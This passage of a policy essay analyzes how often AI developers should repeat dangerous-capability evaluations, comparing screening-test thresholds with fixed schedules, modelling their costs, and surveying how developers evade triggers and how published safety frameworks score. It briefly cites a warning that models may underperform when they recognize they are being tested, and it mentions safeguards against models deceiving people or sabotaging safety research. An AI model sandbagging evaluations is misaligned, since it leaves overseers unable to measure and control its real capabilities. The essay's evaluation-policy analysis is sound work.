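A test of biology or hacking should track the relevant gap better than a general benchmark, but a cheap one may measure the wrong thing. WMDP-Bio is a widely used multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing and the 50 percent at which they had stopped training their own models. A gain of a few points on this test might therefore mean only that a model had become better at guessing. To get a better measure, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

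Knowledge is also only part of what makes a model dangerous. *FUSE* (2026) tested 12 commercial models and separately measured what each model knew, how well it resisted harmful requests and how severe its harmful answers were. None of these measures could replace another, and models with similar knowledge differed markedly in their defenses. Some services also silently dropped requests, in one case up to 78.6 percent of them. A developer that screens a model through its public service could therefore record a low score because of a filter, even if the model itself had become more capable.

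A knowledge test can also give a false alarm. The fine-tuned version of gpt-oss was very good at written biology questions but worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. A developer that screened it only with written questions might have overestimated its ability to give practical help.

Screening tests also go out of date. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, on which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). At first, some people thought the model was no better than GPT-5.5. Many of the benchmarks in the early comparisons were too easy to separate the two, and some testers had used an earlier, weaker checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The difference became clear once testers used harder benchmarks and the stronger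 April version.

UK AISI has had to build harder and harder hacking tests since 2023 to keep up with new models. A developer should replace a screening test before its models approach the maximum score, or the test will stop registering improvements just when they matter most. Barnett and Thiergart warn that models may also underperform when they recognize that they are being tested.

A developer could instead estimate the gap from the general rate of progress. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, and two later models were well ahead of both trends. Over six months, task length would grow by a factor of 1.7 under the first estimate and 2.4 under the second. A developer that relied on the earlier trend would have tested too late.

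### The size of a fine-tune

The size of a fine-tune is easy to record, but the same amount of training can have very different effects. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of biology text they had removed, the models remained substantially resistant to learning it. Other models had learned the biology before the researchers trained them not to use it, and fine-tuning these models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the protection. A developer that triggered tests by the number of tokens, or even by whether the text was about biology, could easily have tested the filtered models and missed the ones that had lost their protection.

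Even a large, skilled fine-tuning effort may not take a model past a danger level. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing, and used OpenAI's own training methods. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model still did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. A large fine-tune is a good reason to run a screening test in the relevant field, but it does little to predict the result.

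Compute and fine-tune size also don't reflect the addition of new tools. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to a question, the models did well. A search tool could supply such passages without further training.

None of these studies followed one model through a series of updates to see how well a screening test predicted the result of its next full evaluation. Developers that keep their old screening scores could check this by running a few full evaluations on models that had passed the screening test and counting how often it had missed a change.

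### How accurate a screening test must be

In the worked example, a threshold costs 3.5 a month if screening is free, and a fixed schedule costs 6.0. The threshold is therefore cheaper only if screening costs less than about 2.5 a month, or 14 percent of the price of a full evaluation. If a full evaluation costs $500,000, which is a rough guess, that limit is about $70,000 a month. At Gemini 4 Neon's prices, a weekly screening test with 100 tasks would cost less than $3,000 a month, so the screening's accuracy is likely to be a bigger problem than its price.

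Suppose the gap is the sum of two parts that wander independently, and the screening test reveals only one of them. The developer runs a full evaluation when the visible part reaches a threshold, which returns both parts to zero. If the visible part accounts for a share r of the variance, and there are T months between full evaluations on average, then:

mean squared gap = s²T × [r/6 + 5(1 − r)/6]

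The first term is the usual result for a threshold. The second comes from the hidden part, which keeps growing until the next full evaluation. Because the threshold makes some waits between evaluations much longer than others, the latest evaluation is 5T/6 months old on average, compared with T/2 under a fixed schedule. The fixed schedule's mean squared gap is s²T/2, so the threshold does better only if r is more than one half.

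| Share of the variance that screening reveals | Lowest total cost per month, with free screening | Most that screening can cost per month, as a share of a full evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 14% |
| 80% | 4.6 | 7.5% |
| 60% | 5.6 | 2% |
| 50% | 6.0 | 0% |
| 0% | 7.7 | Not worth using |

Relying only on a screening test that captures half of the variance is no better than a fixed schedule, even if the test is free. A developer can protect itself by also setting a maximum interval between full evaluations. With the right settings, this combined rule can't do worse than the schedule, apart from the cost of screening, because the developer can set the threshold so high that screening never triggers a full evaluation.

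### How long a jump goes unnoticed

The maximum interval is even more important when capabilities jump. Suppose a developer runs a screening test right after every jump and detects 80 percent of them. Repeating the test doesn't help detect the other 20 percent, because it has no questions about the new skills.

With a six-month maximum interval, the developer finds a missed jump after three months on average. The average delay across all jumps is therefore 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 months. If it screens monthly instead of right after each jump, the jumps it catches go unnoticed for half a month on average, and the overall average rises to 1.0 month.

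Without a maximum interval between full evaluations, a missed jump can go undetected indefinitely. The developer might find it only when a later jump triggers a full evaluation. If jumps come every 25 months on average and screening catches 80 percent of them, a missed jump goes undetected for an average of 25 ÷ 0.8 = about 31 months. The average delay for all jumps is then about 6.3 months, even though the developer finds most of them immediately.

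| Rule | Average time a jump goes unnoticed | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Full evaluation every six months | 3 months | 6 months |
| Full evaluations on random dates, six months apart on average | 6 months | No limit |
| Screening that misses 20%, with a six-month maximum interval | 0.6 months | 6 months |
| Screening that misses 20%, with no maximum interval | 6.3 months | No limit |

A good screening test allows a longer maximum interval. If it misses a share m of the jumps, the best interval in the example rises from 6 months to 6 ÷ √m. With m at 20 percent, the interval is about 13 months and the total cost, excluding screening, is about 3.3 a month, compared with 6.0 for the schedule alone. But a missed jump would go unnoticed for almost seven months on average, which may be far too long for a model near a danger level.

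### Testing before release and on a schedule

A developer knows when it fine-tunes a model or connects it to a new tool, so it can test the changed version before release, as the EU's code requires for some deliberate changes. If the test detects a jump in capability, the developer learns of it without delay. For smaller changes, the developer can run a screening test first, much as Google does, and use the result to decide whether a full evaluation is worthwhile.

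In the example, a jump of 5 that goes unnoticed until the next six-monthly evaluation causes 75 of harm on average, while a full evaluation costs 18. The evaluation is worthwhile if the chance of such a jump is above 18 ÷ 75, or 24 percent. If 30 percent of large fine-tunes cause one, a developer without a screening test should run a full evaluation after each large fine-tune.

Now suppose the developer has a screening test that misses 20 percent of jumps and never gives a false alarm. Out of 100 large fine-tunes, the test finds 24 jumps and misses 6, and the other 70 have no jump. The chance that a model that passes has a hidden jump is 6 ÷ 76, or about 8 percent, so the developer can skip the full evaluation. But if the model is near a danger level and the harm would be four times as large, the evaluation is worthwhile at any chance above 6 percent, so the developer should run it even though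 the model passed the test.

The screening test has to cover the field of the fine-tune and closely related fields. After a biology fine-tune, a general benchmark is not enough, and neither is a biology test on which the model already scores close to the maximum. The developer should also run the test on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

Since a developer often doesn't know when others make changes, it should also repeat full evaluations on a schedule, using the best scaffolds and methods available at each evaluation. If it only repeats the tests it ran at launch, with the same scaffold, it will learn almost nothing about what users have since made possible.

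This schedule can be somewhat slower than one meant to catch every kind of change. If the developer's own changes account for half of the variance and it tests them all before release, only the other half builds up unseen. The best interval in the example is then √(2 × 18 ÷ 0.5), or about 8.5 months, instead of six. A full evaluation before a release also restarts the interval for that model. The schedule therefore matters most for older models that remain available but no longer get updates, since they won't be retested because of a new release.

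A developer that plans to publish a model's weights should make the changes others are likely to make and test the results before release. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss because it believed testing should cover the ways a malicious user could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning. Scheduled evaluations after release are still useful because they can warn governments and other defenders about what the model can now do.

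## Who sets the trigger, and how each kind can be evaded

A bakery that sets the wrong price bears the loss itself, but most of the harm from a dangerous capability that a developer misses would fall on people outside the company. The worked examples so far include all of that harm, but a developer that sets its own threshold or schedule may not take all of it into account.

### A developer that counts a sixteenth of the harm

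Suppose the developer in the main example counts only one sixteenth of the harm. The best threshold is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the harm counted, and the fourth root of 16 is 2, so the developer doubles its threshold. A randomly wandering gap takes four times as long, on average, to reach a threshold twice as far away, so the developer tests a quarter as often. The best interval for a fixed schedule is inversely proportional to the square root of the harm counted, so it also becomes four times as long.

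| | Counting all the harm | Counting one sixteenth |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3.2 | 6.4 |
| Average months between tests, threshold | 10.4 | 41.6 |
| Total cost per month to everyone, threshold | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Months between tests, clock | 6 | 24 |
| Total cost per month to everyone, clock | 6.0 | 12.8 |

The developer gains about 1.0 a month by raising its threshold, mostly from cheaper testing, and everyone else loses about 4.9. The higher threshold is worse for society than a fixed schedule set by someone who counts all the harm (7.4 a month against 6.0). Who sets the threshold or schedule can therefore matter more than which of the two is used.

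The one-sixteenth fraction is invented. A real developer may count more of the harm, because it risks lawsuits and lost customers and many of its staff care about the public. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, so for the largest catastrophes its own share of the harm could be far below a sixteenth.

A developer also has a reason to avoid finding a dangerous capability, because responding to the finding is expensive. Fortune (2026) reports, for example, that stricter security for training and evaluation took "substantial engineering work" after OpenAI's warning about Astra. Suppose a full evaluation costs $500,000 and has a 5 percent chance of a result that costs the developer $30 million in delays and safeguards. The developer then expects to pay $2 million per evaluation, four times the direct cost, and its preferred interval doubles under either rule. If it also counts only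 a sixteenth of the harm, the interval becomes eight times the original, so a six-month schedule becomes one test every four years. The model would need the safeguards whether or not anyone tested it, so their cost is no reason for society to want fewer tests.

Anthropic used a similar argument to justify rewriting its policy in 2026. GovAI explains that reaching a higher capability threshold under the old policy would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. The new policy weakens that incentive by dropping the commitment to pause. GovAI thinks this also makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

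### Small steps and broad wording

A developer can avoid reaching a threshold by dividing a large change into small ones. If its effective compute grows ninefold a year and it releases a model every three months, each model has about 1.7 times the effective compute of the one before. No release would reach a fourfold threshold measured from the previous release, but the third release after a full evaluation would pass one measured from the evaluated model, at 5.2 times its effective compute.

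Splitting can happen without any intent to evade the rule, because frequent releases tend to be small. For GPT-5.1, for example, OpenAI published an addendum to an earlier system card with updated baseline safety measurements for the new versions. A rule that measures change from the last full evaluation, as Google's does, deals with both deliberate and accidental splitting. Anthropic's current rule compares a new model with those whose risks the company has already publicly analyzed. This also works if each analysis rests on new tests. If an analysis could rely on old results, a model could become the new point of comparison without anyone having measured it.

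Developers can also evade a trigger by splitting a change by type. A fine-tune, a search tool and a better scaffold might each look minor when reviewed separately, so the screening test should cover the model with all three.

Broad wording gives a developer more room to evade a trigger than splitting does. Anthropic decides whether a model is "significantly more capable", and Google decides whether a change is "material". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), a review by a GovAI staff member, welcomes Google's clearer account of when it reassesses new versions. But it notes that Google promises to involve outsiders only "as needed" and doesn't explain who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree.

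Companies can also loosen the wording later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the assessment by the research organization SaferAI, compares two earlier versions of Google's policy. In the first, Google said it "will" update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, as its tests and threat models changed, but in the second, the case "may be updated if deemed necessary". xAI likewise changed "would" to "may" in several of its commitments. SaferAI acknowledges that such changes may reflect learning, but outsiders can't tell whether they do if the company gives no reasons.

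Some thresholds depend on what competitors have done. Under the version of Meta's policy that SaferAI rated, a model reaches the top risk level only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack. The same model could therefore drop below that level once a rival released something similar. The Frontier Model Forum has defended some flexibility in thresholds because fixed ones could put a careful company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards.

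### Disputes over what a release required

The best-documented disputes are about missing reports and safeguards. None is directly about whether a developer should have repeated a test, probably in part because outsiders can see whether a report has appeared but usually can't tell whether anyone ran a test.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to everyone for free in March 2025 without a model card, the document that normally describes a model's safety testing. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, by the campaign group PauseAI, a Google manager said no card was due yet because the release was "experimental". Google told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release. When a brief card appeared, an AI governance expert told Fortune that the missing results suggested Google hadn't finished testing. He said Google might instead be holding the results until the model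 reached all its users. British lawmakers later asked the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish its evaluation reports on a set timeline.

OpenAI did not publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 in 2025 because it was "not a frontier model". According to Fortune (2025), the company reasoned that its o3 and o4-mini models did better on many benchmarks. This argument is sensible if the stronger models have been fully evaluated and the benchmarks cover the dangerous fields. But OpenAI benefits from the exemption and also decides whether it applies.

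Discretion doesn't always lead to less testing. Google could have treated Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as a variant of an existing model, but according to The Decoder, the model card describes a comprehensive safety review under the company's framework.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, shows how much can depend on the wording of a trigger. It was the first model that OpenAI rated High for cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods. OpenAI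 had concluded from substitute tests and expert judgment that this model could not, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure the ability. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for autonomous work.

California's law makes such disputes more serious, because a large developer can be liable for breaking its own published framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation according to SaferAI. But each company writes its own framework, so it can reduce its legal risk by promising less or by using terms that are hard to violate. A fine would be much harder to justify for misjudging what counts as "material" than for missing a six-month deadline.

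### How the published policies score

SaferAI rated the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. To get full marks on evaluation frequency, a company had to commit to regular repeat tests with the strongest possible elicitation, timed by both the calendar and the growth in effective compute, and to justify its choice. Six companies scored zero on this criterion, including the one that promised to evaluate "on an ongoing basis".

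| Score on evaluation frequency | Companies |
|---|---|
| 100% | Anthropic (version 2.2, since replaced) |
| 90% | Naver |
| 75% | Microsoft |
| 50% | G42, Magic |
| 10% | Google DeepMind |
| 0% | OpenAI, Meta, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere |

Naver, a South Korean internet company, promised to test every three months or whenever performance rose sixfold.

A policy scored zero can still address timing. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts nine of the same twelve policies as addressing evaluation frequency, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI's policy, for instance, defines which releases it covers but sets no interval between evaluations.

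A high score from SaferAI doesn't guarantee good testing, because SaferAI rated what companies had written. SaferAI suggests that companies further from the frontier may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out. xAI had promised to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card.

### Rushed tests, timed releases and redundant reports

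An outsider needs very little information to check whether a developer is keeping to a fixed schedule. If the developer has promised a full evaluation every six months, the dates of the last two are enough, and no one has to agree on what "material" means.

However, the dates don't show how good the tests were, and a deadline can encourage a developer to rush. Anthropic gave this as a reason for extending its testing interval from three months to six after finishing one round three days late. Suppose a thorough test finds every jump in capability, while a rushed one misses a share m of them at random. With thorough tests every six months, a jump goes unnoticed for three months on average. With rushed tests every three months, the average is 1.5 + 3m/(1 − m) months, which equals three months when m is one third. Judged on speed of detection alone, the longer interval is therefore better only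 if the rushed tests miss more than a third of the jumps, but it also halves the number of evaluations.

A developer can also time a release to fall just after a test. In the example with jumps of 5, a jump causes 75 of harm on average before a six-monthly test finds it. If the developer introduces the change the day after a test, the harm doubles to 150. Requiring a test before the release of any large deliberate change solves this. Surprise test dates would not, because the developer could wait for any test to finish, and the next would still be six months away on average.

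Industry has objected most to the paperwork. The second draft of the EU's Code of Practice, dated December 19, 2024 (Heuking, *The practical guide to general-purpose AI models*, 2025), would have made companies report every six months on whether they were following their safety frameworks and whether the frameworks were adequate. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a two-page submission to the German economy ministry, calls this requirement "not risk-based". Microsoft's German subsidiary sent the submission in February 2025, according to the lobby register (*EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)*, 2025).

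Microsoft argued that the reports would take engineers and researchers away from safety work to produce redundant documents. It wanted companies to report when they changed their frameworks, and to update a model's report after a major change in the model's risk profile. This was part of a broader complaint that the draft would lock in safety methods that were still changing quickly, instead of specifying results and letting companies choose how to achieve them. About a month later, twelve digital industry associations said in an open letter that the third draft still required too much reporting, according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*.

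Microsoft was right that a report on an unchanged model, with no new tests behind it, gives a regulator very little information. But under its alternative, the duty to report begins only after someone, normally the developer, notices a major shift in risk. A company that isn't looking for a change could comply for years without reporting one. Microsoft objected only to scheduled reports, and it seems to accept this point for testing, since its own framework commits it to re-evaluating models at least every six months to allow for better fine-tuning and tools.

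The final Code kept a six-month update but exempts unchanged models, which removes many of the redundant reports. A company still has to establish that nothing has changed.

### What outside review would change

If an outsider who counted all the harm set the threshold in the main example, the total cost would fall from 7.4 to 3.5 a month. That monthly saving is about 22 percent of the price of a full evaluation, so if an evaluation costs $500,000, outside oversight that achieved the saving would be worth up to about $110,000 a month.

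Under the EU's Code, companies still choose how much risk they will accept, but CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University, stresses that they must define measurable risk levels in advance. This makes it harder to relax a standard just before a release. CSET also criticizes the Code for requiring companies to publish summaries of their reports only under limited conditions, so the public will see little of the evidence.

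Publishing screening results would make a threshold almost as easy to check as a fixed schedule. Before running the screening test, a developer would need to disclose the score that triggers a full evaluation. Afterwards, it would need to disclose the scores of the new model and the last fully evaluated model. Anyone could then see whether the new model had crossed the threshold, and how the gains from a series of small releases were adding up. For biology, where details might help an attacker, the developer could give the results to a regulator confidentially.

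Published scores would not show whether the developer had seriously tried to elicit the model's capabilities or had tested a version that refuses to answer. To check that, reviewers need enough access to the model to repeat some of the tests. In SaferAI's ratings, none of the twelve companies scored above 50 percent for letting outsiders replicate its evaluations, and all scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators write. In its submission, Microsoft opposed giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access, which it considered far beyond the current practice of having selected testers work under security and confidentiality rules. Anthropic has argued that broader outside review of its risk reports isn't yet feasible because no well-established organizations do this work. GovAI replies that Anthropic would help create such organizations by committing to use them.

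Disclosure could also lead developers to screen less often, if a high screening score brings bad publicity or expensive safeguards. With a fixed schedule for the screening tests, a missing result would be obvious.

Outside review also has to be quick to be useful as a trigger. METR's review of Anthropic's automated-research assessment was too slow for this, coming out sixteen weeks after the date the assessment described. Checking a few screening scores against a preset threshold is a much smaller job, and a reviewer with access to the model could probably do it in days.
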